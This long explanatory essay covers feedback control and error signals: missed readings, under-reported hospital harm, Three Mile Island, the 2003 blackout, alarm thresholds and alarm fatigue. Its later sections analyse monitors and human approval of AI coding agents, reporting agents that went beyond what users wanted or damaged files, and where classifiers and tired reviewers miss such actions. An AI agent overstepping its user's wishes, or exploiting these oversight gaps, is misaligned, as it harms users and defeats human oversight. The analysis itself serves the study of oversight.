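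For a single quantity that grows by a factor of a at each step, the critical value of λ, the probability that a measurement arrives, is 1 − 1/a². Each missed measurement multiplies the squared error of the estimate by roughly a², while each further miss makes a run of misses less likely by a factor of 1 − λ. If a² × (1 − λ) is less than 1, long runs become rare faster than their errors grow, and the average squared error stays finite. In the clinic, 20 per cent growth makes a² equal to 1.44, so about 31 per cent of the readings must arrive. More precise readings would not lower that figure, because the error grows when readings are missing.

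Near the critical value, a small change in the arrival rate can greatly change the estimation error. Sinopoli and colleagues simulated a system with 25 per cent growth, for which the critical rate is 36 per cent. They reported that raising the arrival rate from 30 to 40 per cent cut the estimation error by about three orders of magnitude.

These figures also assume that the receiver makes the best use of each reading, giving it more weight after a long silence. Sinopoli and colleagues compared this with an estimator that gives every reading the same weight. If that weight is the best one for a signal with no losses, the required arrival rate in the 25 per cent example rises from 36 to about 45 per cent under their formula. An office that treats the first report in a year like a routine monthly update therefore needs more reports than one that gives it more weight.

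The critical rate is a less absolute threshold than it appears. *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations* (Censi, 2009) shows that it depends on how the error is averaged. If the average size of the error matters, rather than the average of its square, the critical rate is 1 − 1/a, which is only 17 per cent for 20 per cent growth. Some other ways of averaging give no critical rate.

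Suppose a quarter of the readings arrive, a share between the two thresholds. At any given moment there is about a 1 in 300 chance that the last twenty readings are all missing, and twenty steps of growth multiply an error by 38. These rare episodes make the average squared error infinite, though the average error stays finite. Whether a quarter is enough therefore depends on how bad a rare, very large error would be. Such an error might be tolerable in a clinic's waiting times but not in a reactor.

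When several quantities grow at once, the required arrival rate is at least 1 − 1/a², where a is the growth factor of the fastest-growing quantity. Sinopoli and colleagues could find only upper and lower limits for the exact value in general. *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2010) later computed it under mild conditions.

The assumption most likely to fail in an organisation is that losses are independent of the error. Sinopoli and colleagues recognised this problem in their own application, where a target near the edge of the network would be both in an unusual position and harder to detect. When people suppress reports of large errors, they create this dependence deliberately. If staff report every error below ten days and hide every larger one, the arrival rate could be 100 per cent for years, well above any threshold.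 If a shock then takes the error to eleven days, the reports stop and the error grows by 20 per cent a month with nothing to correct it.

### What a bit of information is worth

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, derived a limit that applies to any kind of system, linear or not. They measured uncertainty about the system's state by its entropy, in bits, and asked how far a controller could reduce it:

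reduction with feedback ≤ best reduction without feedback + information gathered

The information a controller gathers is the mutual information between its state and the system's, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Each bit it gathers adds at most one bit of control.

The paper's example has two states and a controller that can either leave the state alone or flip it. For instance, a pump is equally likely to be on or off, and an operator in another room wants it off but has only a button that switches it to the opposite state. Without feedback, pressing the button leaves the odds at fifty-fifty, so she can't make the pump more likely to be off. An accurate indicator light gives her one bit of information, which is enough to ensure the pump is off every time.

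If the light is wrong one time in ten, in either direction, it gives her only 0.53 bits of information. When she acts on it, she gets the pump off nine times in ten, which leaves 0.47 bits of the original one bit of uncertainty. She has reduced the uncertainty by as much as the information she received, which meets the test of optimal control proposed in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*. If the light is stuck on "off", it gives her no information.

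The other term on the right-hand side covers control that needs no information. If the operator had a separate "off" button, she could press it without looking, much as Ashby's tortoise relies on its shell. Feedback helps most where no such action exists. Touchette and Lloyd applied their bound to chaotic systems, in which every available action stretches small uncertainties, and found that the controller must gather at least enough information at each step to offset the stretching. For a stretch of 20 per cent, this is 0.26 bits, which matches the data-rate theorem.

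Low entropy does not guarantee success. If the pump were always on, its state would have zero entropy, but the operator would have failed completely. Touchette and Lloyd therefore called the ability to limit entropy a prerequisite of control. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) restates their inequality and makes clear that it covers only one action at a time. Repeated actions need a separate result.

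### Applying the theorems to organisations

The 31 per cent figure from the filtering model cannot be used as a minimum for hospital incident reporting. In the model, the arrival rate is the share of moments at which a reading of the whole error gets through, and one such reading makes up for all the missed ones before it. A hospital's reporting rate is the share of separate incidents that staff report, and a report of one wrong dose does not reveal an earlier one that nobody reported.

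The growth factor is another obstacle. Engineers can often measure it for a machine, but nobody knows by what percentage a hospital's errors grow each month, or whether that percentage stays the same. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* gives the separate analysis required to allow for even some uncertainty about the system being controlled. The data-rate theorem also assumes that the sender and receiver have agreed on the most efficient possible code, and no incident form is nearly that efficient.

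Organisations are nonlinear systems. In a linear system, the same formula applies whether the aim is to hold the system at one point, keep it within a region or bring it back from anywhere. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* describes these as fundamentally different problems for nonlinear systems. For example, a clinic may easily handle a wait two days over target but be unable to recover from one thirty days over, because by then its nurses have begun to resign.

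The theorems still help show where reporting matters most. Errors that compound need more frequent reports than errors that accumulate steadily, and each error that grows on its own needs separate information. A reporting rate is not very informative unless someone also knows which reports are missing.

### When the signal is sound and control still fails

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) classifies failures of control instead of calculating their effects. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control in this sense requires the ability to set and change goals, a working loop of sensing, decision and intervention, enough capacity to deal with disturbances (Ashby's requisite variety), and subsystems whose goals fit those of the whole.

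One account lists four main ways for sensing to fail: distortion and bias, insufficient granularity, lagging indicators and total sensor failure. Insufficient granularity works much like a threshold. For example, a truck driver who has forgotten his glasses can see other vehicles but not a child running into the road. A lagging indicator corresponds to delay, as when a political party relies on an opinion poll taken before a scandal. A driver blinded by low sun has lost almost the whole signal.

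Attenuation, offsets, ceilings and one-sided reporting would all count as distortion or bias in this scheme. It helps to separate them because, in the clinic example, the error settles with attenuation or an offset but grows without limit with a ceiling or one-sided reporting. Chin and colleagues also describe a problem that a loop with only one number cannot represent. A bus company decides which routes to cut using data from its timetable app, and so overlooks elderly passengers who don't use the app, though its figures for app users may be accurate. One bad sensor can also cause a disaster when the others work. They cite Air France Flight 447, where ice crystals temporarily blocked the airspeed sensors and the loss of reliable readings led to the loss of the aircraft.

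The rest of their framework concerns failures that better reporting would not fix. A paramedic facing several critical patients may be unable to choose between them, and a doctor may prescribe the right antibiotic but obtain it too late. A heater that copes with ordinary winters may be too weak for a blizzard. Their examples are illustrations and don't show how often each kind of failure occurs, but the clinic's arithmetic supports the general point. Each path in the earlier table can also arise when the manager receives an accurate and prompt report every month:

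| What the error does | Fault in the signal | Fault elsewhere that has the same effect | Where it belongs in Chin and colleagues' framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settles at 4 | Reports halved | Only half of the planned extra sessions take place | Intervention |
| Settles at 7 | Reports understated by 5 | The clinic works to a target five days longer than the hospital wants | Goal alignment |
| Cycles between 6 and 10 | No report below 10 | The manager refuses to act below 10 | Decision |
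| Grows by 0.5 a month | Reports capped at 1 | Extra sessions can take off at most half a day a month | Capacity |
| Grows by 1 a month | Good news only | The manager cannot decide what to do | Decision |
| Swings ever more widely | Reports three months late | Extra sessions take three months to arrange | Intervention |

A sound error signal is therefore necessary for feedback control but not sufficient. A long wait at a clinic can persist because the report is wrong or because the response is inadequate. These faults need different remedies, so a new reporting form will not help a clinic that has no spare doctors. To find out which fault a clinic has, somebody has to measure the wait independently and compare it with the report. If patients are waiting twelve days over target and the manager's report shows 12, the fault is in the response, whereas if it shows 1, the fault is in the report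 and she has not had the chance to respond.

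## Why silence does not show that all is well

A manager whose report shows 1 when patients are waiting twelve days over target at least has a figure that somebody can check, but sometimes there is no figure. Suppose a manager usually receives four or five reports of drug errors a month from a hospital ward, and then receives none. The nurses may have made no errors, perhaps because new labels have made two similar drugs easier to tell apart. They may have made as many as ever but stopped reporting them. Or the reporting software may have stopped forwarding their reports. The manager cannot tell which of these happened from the lack of reports alone. If the labels are working, she should leave the ward alone. If the staff have stopped reporting errors, she needs to find out why, and if the software has failed, she needs a technician.

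### Ashby's flat record

A quiet record can be reassuring. The buyer choosing between Ashby's two water baths took the one with the flat temperature record. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* makes the same point about an air-conditioner, which is failing if someone indoors with the blinds drawn can tell from the room's temperature that the day is getting hot.

But Ashby's buyer knew more than the chart showed him. He had tested both baths for a day against similar disturbances, and he assumed the thermometers worked. Without that test and that assumption, the line might have been flat because nobody opened the lid that day or because the thermometer had stuck at 37 °C. If an attendant had written down the readings, the line might also have been flat because the attendant left out the awkward ones.

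A signal can be right most of the time and still carry no information, as a stuck thermometer can. Ashby took an example from Shannon, in which a line carries a stream of 0s and 1s and one symbol in a hundred arrives wrong. The information lost is not one per cent, because the share of correct symbols does not measure how much information arrived. If the line were cut, the recipient could toss a coin for each symbol and get about half of them right while receiving no information. Similarly, if one ward in five has a problem, a dead reporting system gives the right impression of the other four. It is 80 per cent accurate but carries no information, because the inbox would be just as empty if every ward had a problem.

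### How much silence is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that something is wrong when no report has arrived. Let p be the chance of a fault before anyone looks for reports, and r the reporting rate. If there are no false alarms,

P(fault | no report) = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)]

The numerator is the chance of a fault that nobody reports. The denominator adds the chance that there is no fault, which gives the total chance of hearing nothing.

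Take 1,000 wards, of which 200 have a fault in their drug procedures (p = 20 per cent):

| Share of faults reported | Wards that report | Silent wards | Silent wards with a fault | Chance of a fault, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine in ten | 180 | 820 | 20 | 2.4% |
| Two in ten | 40 | 960 | 160 | 16.7% |
| None (dead channel) | 0 | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

If a ward sends no report, the chance that it has a fault falls from 20 per cent to about 2.4 per cent with good reporting, but only to about 17 per cent with poor reporting. A manager who treats a silent ward as safe when reporting is poor is therefore relying almost entirely on what she believed before. False alarms make little difference. If one in ten wards without a fault also sent a report, the figures would rise to 2.7 and 18 per cent.

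The manager can't work out r by counting reports, because the number she should expect depends only on p multiplied by r. Suppose reports fall from 180 to 40. The number of faulty wards may have fallen from 200 to about 44, with staff still reporting nine in ten, or there may still be 200, with staff now reporting only two in ten. Either way, she gets 40 reports and 960 wards stay silent, but about 4 of the silent wards are faulty in the first case and 160 in the second.

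A longer silence is stronger evidence that a ward has no fault only if a faulty ward that has been silent so far might still report. Suppose that 20 per cent of wards have a fault that lasts all year, and that each month, independently, there is a 20 per cent chance that somebody on a faulty ward reports it. After twelve silent months, the chance that a ward has a fault is down to 1.7 per cent. Now suppose instead that two in ten faulty wards always report and the other eight never do. The average reporting rate is the same, but the chance of a fault is 17 per cent after one silent month and still 17 per cent after twelve, because every faulty ward that was going to report did so in the first month.

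### Hospital units that recorded more errors

In the early 1990s Amy Edmondson, a Harvard researcher who studies how organisations learn, joined a team measuring drug errors in hospitals. She expected nursing units with better leadership and teamwork to have fewer errors, but her 1996 paper reported that they had more.

Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of that paper, describes a study of eight units chosen at random from two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, medical investigators looked for drug errors by reading patients' charts every day, visiting the units and collecting confidential written reports. They counted errors that had harmed a patient or could have. The rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days, a tenfold difference. Separately, 159 of the 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists who received a survey about their unit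 answered it.

Units whose staff thought well of the nurse manager's coaching had higher detected error rates, with a correlation of 0.74 (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). Rates were also higher in units whose staff thought well of the unit's performance (0.76) and the relationships within it (0.74). The link became slightly stronger when Edmondson allowed for the severity of patients' illness, which counts against the explanation that the best teams got the sickest patients. She concluded that a detected error rate reflects both the errors people make and their willingness to report them.

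Some of her evidence directly supports this reading. Coaching had a correlation of 0.79 with errors known only from voluntary reports, but 0.31 with errors that also turned up in the charts. We would expect this pattern if good managers affect how many errors staff report more than how many they make. Harmful drug reactions that involved no human error showed no link with leadership. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor the survey, observed the units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. His ranking largely matched the error rates, with one unit out of place. Harvard Magazine quotes a nurse from one of the punitive units, who said she "was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad".

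With only eight units, however, the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could easily be chance. The survey's score for willingness to report had a correlation of only 0.55 with the error rate, which was not significant by the paper's test. As Psych Safety notes, Edmondson said clearly that her data could not separate errors made from errors detected, and that the idea that open units make fewer errors was speculation. The study is good evidence against ranking units by their reported errors and rewarding those with the fewest, but it doesn't show that the units with the most reports were the safest.

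### More reports or more errors?

A ward that files twenty reports a month may simply be dangerous. If managers attributed every high count to openness and every low count to fear, no number of reports could count against a ward, and the reports would be useless as error signals. The Bayes calculation doesn't help here because it needs a value for r.

To find one, somebody has to count the errors a second time, on the same wards and in the same months, by a method that doesn't depend on the willingness of staff to report. Comparing the two counts over time separates the explanations:

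| Staff reports | Independent count of errors | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rise | Steady | Staff are reporting a larger share of errors |
| Rise | Rises as much | Staff are making more errors |
| Fall | Falls as much | Staff are making fewer errors |
| Fall | Steady | Staff are reporting less, or reports are getting lost |

The second count can be incomplete and still be used to estimate the total. Suppose staff on a ward report 40 errors, reviewers find 100 by reading the charts, and 20 errors appear on both lists. Staff reported 20 of the 100 errors that the reviewers found, so their reporting rate is about 20 per cent. If 40 reports are 20 per cent of the errors, there were about 200 altogether, and the reviewers missed half of them. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking some and counting the marked ones in a second catch.

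Estimating the reporting rate from the overlap between two lists of errors works only if an error's chance of being on one list does not depend on whether it is on the other. In a hospital the two are likely to be linked. A nurse who hides a wrong dose may also leave it out of the chart, and a dramatic error will probably appear on both lists. These links make the overlap larger than it would be if the lists were independent, so the true reporting rate is lower than the estimate.

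### Harm that hospitals did not record

The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has made this comparison on a national scale. It randomly sampled 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018 and were covered by Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. Nurses first screened the medical records for clues to possible harm, such as a note that the patient had fallen. The full review found 299 events in which care had harmed a patient. Investigators then asked the hospitals whether their own systems had captured each event.

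HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) found that hospitals gave answers on 266 of the events and had captured 94 of them, or 35 per cent. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* adds that 49 per cent were definitely missing from the hospitals' systems, and that investigators couldn't tell for the other 16 per cent. The capture rate was therefore between 35 and 51 per cent. The title of HHS OIG's main report, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, matches the upper end of that range.

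About 25 per cent of the patients suffered harm. If each harmed patient had suffered only one harmful event, these figures imply that a patient with no event on the hospital's system would still have had roughly a 14 to 18 per cent chance of having been harmed. The true figure is probably a little lower, because some patients suffered several events, which gave the hospital more chances to notice.

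HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), an earlier round of the same work, found a much lower capture rate of 14 per cent. The office estimated at the time that 27 per cent of patients suffered harm. On the same rough assumption, a patient with a clean record still had a 24 per cent chance of having been harmed.

The change may reflect improvement, as the later memo suggests, but the 2012 figure covers incident reporting systems, while the 2025 figure covers "incident reporting or other surveillance systems". According to Fierce Healthcare, the hospitals most often found the 94 events by reviewing medical records or monitoring patients in real time. Hospitals may well have become better at looking for harm without their staff becoming more willing to report it.

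For 46 per cent of the missed events, hospitals said that staff had not considered what happened to be harm, and for 18 per cent they said that it was not their practice to record events of that kind. Fear was therefore not the main explanation they gave. Some of these omissions are reasonable, because the review counted all harm, and HHS OIG judged that better care could have prevented only 43 per cent of it. Many of the missing records therefore concerned known side effects of treatment rather than mistakes. But hospitals were no more likely to record severe events than temporary ones, so a manager can't assume that the events she doesn't hear about are trivial.

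More reports were lost between hospitals and outside authorities. Federal or state rules required hospitals to pass on 15 of the 94 captured events, and they passed on 5. State authorities should have received 8 and received 1. The seven missing events included two that contributed to a patient's death and two that caused permanent harm. One of the deaths followed a five-day delay in operating on a patient with dying intestinal tissue, and hospital staff could not confirm to investigators whether anyone had reported the event. The investigators counted "don't know" as not reported, and 15 events are too few for a precise rate. Even so, state officials who received no reports from a hospital learned very little about whether patients had been harmed there.

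Even the captured events often led to no improvements. The investigators had enough information on 48 of them to follow what happened next. Hospitals had investigated 17 of these, and 11 of those investigations led to improvements such as staff training or closer monitoring.

### A light that showed the command

Hospital staff could have reported the missing events, but operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania relied on an instrument that could not show the fault.

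Early on 28 March 1979, pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped, and pressure rose in one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island. A relief valve opened to let the pressure out. It should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open, and the reactor's cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The operators believed the valve was shut because a light on the control panel had gone out. But the light went out when the control system cut the power that held the valve open, whether or not the valve had closed. Other readings suggested that the system held too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply, and about half of the reactor core melted.

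The light would go out whether the valve closed or stuck, so the reporting rate for a stuck valve was zero. By Bayes' rule, an operator who thought beforehand that the valve had a one in fifty chance of sticking should have thought the same afterwards. The light would have revealed a control system that failed to send the command, but that was not the fault that happened. Wiener's railway signalman avoided this problem with a telltale that showed where the signal arm was, rather than where he had moved the lever.

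A thermometer on the pipe beyond the valve provided a second measurement, independent of the light. It showed that the pipe was hot, as it would be with steam and water pouring through it. But one of the valves on that line had been leaking slightly for some time, so the operators were used to high readings there. A high reading could mean the old leak or a serious new one, which made it weak evidence for either. The operators also had more than a hundred alarms to deal with. After the accident, US regulators required plants to fit instruments that detect the valve's position directly.

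### An alarm system that stopped

Shortly after 2.14 p.m. on 14 August 2003, a fault halted the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio. The software was supposed to sound an alarm and display a message whenever something changed on the grid, but it gave no sign that it had stopped. Readings from the grid still reached the computers, and an operator who called up the right display could have seen them, but nothing alerted anyone to a change.

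Between 3.05 and 3.41 p.m., three of FirstEnergy's main transmission lines sagged into trees and shut down, and the operators received no alarm for any of them. The company's computer staff knew that the servers running the alarm software had failed, and they restarted them at about the time the first line went down. But they did not check with the control room that the alarms were working again. The operators realised that their system was in serious trouble only at about 3.40, largely because people kept phoning about failed lines. Soon after 4 p.m. the failure spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario, and about 50 million people lost power.

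Silence is stronger evidence of a fault when a channel is usually busy. Suppose an alarm system has a one per cent chance of being dead in any given hour, and that when it works it produces an average of five alarms an hour at random times. A working system would go an hour without an alarm less than once in a hundred hours. After one silent hour, the chance that the system is dead is about 60 per cent. If it normally produced one alarm an hour, the same silence would raise that chance only to about 3 per cent. Silence is almost no evidence of failure on a channel that is rarely used, so somebody has to test the channel, for example with a regular signal that means only "still working".

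FirstEnergy's operators had one early chance to find out that their alarms were not working. At 2.32 p.m., before any of the three lines had failed, the neighbouring company AEP rang to say that a line the two companies shared had briefly shut down and reconnected. FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm for it. The joint US and Canadian task force that investigated the blackout found that he dismissed the call as inaccurate or irrelevant to his system, and did not look into why AEP's information differed from his own. Doubting the caller would have been reasonable if his alarms had been working, but they had been down for about a quarter of an hour, and the call was the best evidence he had of the fault.

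## When error signals need filtering

FirstEnergy's operators had no alarms, but those at Three Mile Island had to find one stuck valve amid more than a hundred alarms. More signals would not have helped at Three Mile Island. Every receiver, like Ashby's general, can handle only so many signals. When there are more, some will go unread, and unless somebody chooses which to read, the selection is left to chance. Even a receiver with time to read everything can do harm by acting on all of it, because some reported errors aren't real.

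### Correcting errors that are not real

Suppose the clinic's reported monthly waiting time comes from a small sample of patients, so it is wrong by a random amount, typically three days either way. Demand is steady and the true wait is on target. If the manager corrects the whole reported error every month, she adds sessions when the sample contains slow cases and cuts them when it contains quick ones. Each correction pushes the true wait off target by the size of the sampling error, so the wait varies by about three days when it would have stayed on target without her corrections.

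She does less damage if she takes off only a fraction q of the reported error. The true error then keeps a share 1 − q of last month's error and gains q times the new noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ, the standard deviation of the true error settles at

σ × √(q / (2 − q))

With σ at three days, that comes to 1.7 days when q is 0.5 and 0.7 days when q is 0.1. But if demand starts adding a day a month again, the average error will settle at 1/q, which is 2 days when q is 0.5 and 10 days when q is 0.1. The gentler response therefore reduces the effect of noise on the clinic but makes it slower to correct real problems.

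Averaging the last four reports would halve the noise, but it would make the information older, and such delays can cause the control loop to oscillate. Ignoring small errors has a drawback too, as with the clinic's ten-day reporting threshold.

### Misses and false alarms

Many error signals involve a choice between raising an alarm and staying silent. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this choice with eye pressure, which tends to be high in people with glaucoma. In its example, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. A doctor who treats 30 or more as a warning will miss some disease and alarm some healthy patients. If she lowers the threshold to 20, she will miss less disease but alarm more healthy patients. Only evidence that separates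 the two groups more clearly can reduce both mistakes at once.

According to Swets and colleagues, a radiologist reading breast X-rays who follows up every woman with at least a 5 per cent chance of cancer might find 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly alarm 20 of every 100 healthy women. If she lowered the threshold to 2 per cent, she might find 95 cancers but alarm 50 healthy women.

The better threshold depends partly on what each mistake costs. If p is the probability of a fault, given the evidence, an alarm is worth raising when

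p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

A threshold of 5 per cent therefore makes sense if a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and a threshold of 2 per cent if it is 49 times as bad.

The best setting for an alarm also depends on the base rate, which is how common the problem is. Suppose 1,000 women attend routine screening, of whom 5 have cancer, and doctors refer another 1,000 with symptoms, of whom 200 do. Suppose also that the test has a strict and a lenient setting, each with the same detection and false-alarm rates in both groups. Switching from strict to lenient would find less than one extra cancer in the screening group and raise about 300 more false alarms, or roughly 400 for each extra cancer. Among the referred women, it would find 30 more cancers and raise 240 more false alarms, or 8 for each extra cancer. Someone who considers a missed cancer 49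 times as bad as a false alarm should therefore choose the lenient setting for the referred women and the strict one for screening.

### A million actions a day

Harmful actions by AI agents are much rarer than cancer in a screening clinic. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, ten of them harmful, and a monitor detects 99 per cent of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. The monitor will flag about 9.9 harmful actions and 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in a thousand will be correct. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, pointed out that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often give mostly false warnings.

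If each flag takes two minutes to read, the company needs about 42 people working eight-hour days to read them all. Each person will see a flag that marks a real problem about once every four days.

The company can raise the threshold. The table below assumes that the monitor gives every action a suspicion score, and that the scores of harmless and harmful actions form two bell curves of equal width, positioned to match the rates in the first row.

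| False-alarm rate | Harmful actions caught, out of 10 a day | False alarms a day | Hours of review a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9 | 10,000 | 334 |
| 0.1% | 9.4 | 1,000 | 34 |
| 0.01% | 8.2 | 100 | 3.6 |
| 0.001% | 6.5 | 10 | 0.6 |

Moving from the first row to the second saves 300 hours of review a day but lets through one more harmful action every two days, so it saves about 610 hours for each extra miss. The next step saves 26 hours for each extra miss, and the last saves less than two. A company that would spend up to 100 hours of review to stop one harmful action should choose the second row.

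It should also choose the second row if its staff can read only about 1,000 flags a day. With the 1 per cent setting, they would read one flag in ten and find about one harmful action a day. With the 0.1 per cent setting, the monitor would flag fewer harmful actions, but staff could read nearly every flag and find about nine a day.

The bell curves are only an assumption, but Anthropic has published figures for a real filter. Its coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a second AI program, called a classifier, blocks actions it labels dangerous. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a fast first stage blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 per cent of dangerous ones. A slower second stage re-examined the actions the first had blocked. Together, the two stages blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions but missed 17 per cent of dangerous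 ones.

The 17 per cent miss rate comes from only 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, so the true rate could plausibly lie between about 9 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Reviewers could look for that mistake without rereading every action.

OpenAI has used a much stricter filter on its own staff's coding agents. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that over five months the company monitored tens of millions of agent sessions and sent about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts to human reviewers, about seven a day. Many came from OpenAI's deliberate tests. People can read seven alerts a day carefully, but the low number doesn't show how much the monitor missed. Employees also reported some interactions separately, and the monitor had flagged all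 of them. This suggests that it catches the problems employees notice, but those are probably also the easiest for a monitor to detect.

### How false alarms change the response

All these calculations assume that people treat the thousandth flag like the first. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton tested that assumption in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995). They gave 138 students a demanding task while alarms went off, and 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the alarms were true, depending on the condition. About 90 per cent of the students matched their response rate to the reliability of the alarms, and most of the rest responded to every alarm or to none.

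Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms is a poor policy. If a quarter of the alarms are true and a student answers a quarter of them at random, the student will miss three-quarters of the real emergencies on average. When the student can't tell true alarms from false ones, either all of them are worth answering or none are.

If reviewers of AI flags behaved the same way, they would act on about one harmful action every hundred days at the company's 1 per cent setting, and on two or three a day at the 0.001 per cent setting. This extrapolates far beyond the experiment, because no alarm in it was less than 25 per cent reliable, and reviewers can investigate a flag. But the direction of the effect is a reason to set stricter thresholds than the cost of reviewing alone would justify.

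Hospitals have the same problem on a large scale. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* cites a figure of about 820 device alarms a day for each adult in intensive care, or one every 105 seconds. Nurses who hear this many alarms can become desensitised and respond late or not at all, which researchers call alarm fatigue. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* describes nurses ignoring alarms or wrongly turning them off. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, made safer alarm systems a national goal in 2014.

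Estimates of how many alarms are useless differ widely. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites one study in which 70.8 per cent of alarms were valid and another in which only 16.9 per cent correctly identified a change in the patient or a fault in a machine. Part of the gap probably comes from differing definitions. An alarm for a brief dip in oxygen can be accurate yet need no response if the level recovers within seconds. An international standard counts an alarm as actionable only if staff should step in within a certain time to prevent or reverse a decline. Fewer than 23 per cent of intensive-care alarms meet that definition, according to *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*.

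The harm from ignored alarms is harder to measure. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* cites 566 alarm-related deaths reported by the US Food and Drug Administration. That total alone doesn't show how many patients died because staff had stopped listening to alarms, since it could also include deaths in which a monitor never sounded.

Missed events also do harm, so cutting false alarms can go too far. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, a laboratory study of people working with an imperfect alert system, found that alerts that tended to miss events hurt performance. A system with four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on the other task. The monitoring company's strictest setting has about three false alarms for every miss, while its most lenient has about 100,000.

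### Approving an agent's actions

By default, the coding agent Claude Code asked its user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Each request was a warning that the next step might be an error. Anthropic found that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97 per cent, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026).

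Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading them. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The auto-mode classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

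The testers refused about 17 per cent of requests early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more. Fatigue is a natural explanation, though testers who had clicked through 50 requests may have been hasty from the start. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, and the testers were working on a practice project with nothing of their own to lose. Its engineers had earlier written that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checks every action, but the experiment suggests that few people do.

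Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time and clicked through familiar prompts. Other users filter prompts out, and by June 2026 about 48 per cent of people using Claude Code from the command line had set rules that let it run any command, or nearly any, without asking.

User review can fail because requests contain too little information, as well as because there are too many of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request gave the user too little information; some reports involved both. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows any code in that file to run, and reading the request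 more carefully would not reveal the danger.

Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it submits for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. People may find more to dislike in a plan, but a plan also gives them something they can judge. Another remedy is to let the agent work freely inside a sandbox, an isolated area where it can do little damage. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut requests by 84 per cent, but notes that a sandbox protects users only if somebody has configured it correctly.

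*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) modelled a reviewer who grows more likely to approve everything as requests accumulate. In the model, referring more actions to the reviewer can make a system less safe, because the extra requests leave the reviewer less attention for the dangerous ones. The result depends on how quickly the reviewer is assumed to tire, and only studies of real people can show whether that assumption is realistic.

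### Beer's summaries and alarms

The management theorist Stafford Beer applied Ashby's law to the design of whole organisations. A market produces more variety than a firm's managers can absorb. In *The Viable System Model*, Beer (1989) concluded that the firm must reduce the variety that reaches them, increase the variety of their responses, or both. In his design, units sit inside larger units, like a ward in a department in a hospital. Each unit handles most of its own disturbances and sends a summary to the level above.

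Beer therefore saw attenuation as a normal part of management, but knew it could go wrong. Businessballs' *The Viable System Model* quotes his remark that "the lethal variety attenuator is sheer ignorance".

Summaries are particularly likely to leave out rare, serious errors. Suppose a report of such an error has to pass through five levels, and the person at each level recognises its importance and passes it on nine times in ten. The report would reach the top only 59 per cent of the time, even if nobody softened bad news on purpose. Adding a direct route that works nine times in ten would raise the figure to about 96 per cent, provided the two routes fail independently.

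Psych Safety's summary of Beer's 1972 book *Brain of the Firm* describes an "algedonic" signal as an alarm that bypasses the management hierarchy when routine reporting fails. Beer took the name from the Greek words for pain and pleasure. It includes pleasure because the signal can also indicate unexpectedly good performance.

Like pain, an algedonic signal doesn't need to include a diagnosis. In *Brain of the Firm*, Beer imagined a computer on wheels in a burning building. It has no thermometer and no concept of fire, but when its internal check calculations come out wrong, it drives out. Such a signal takes very little capacity to carry and, like a thermostat's signal, can cover dangers that nobody listed in advance.

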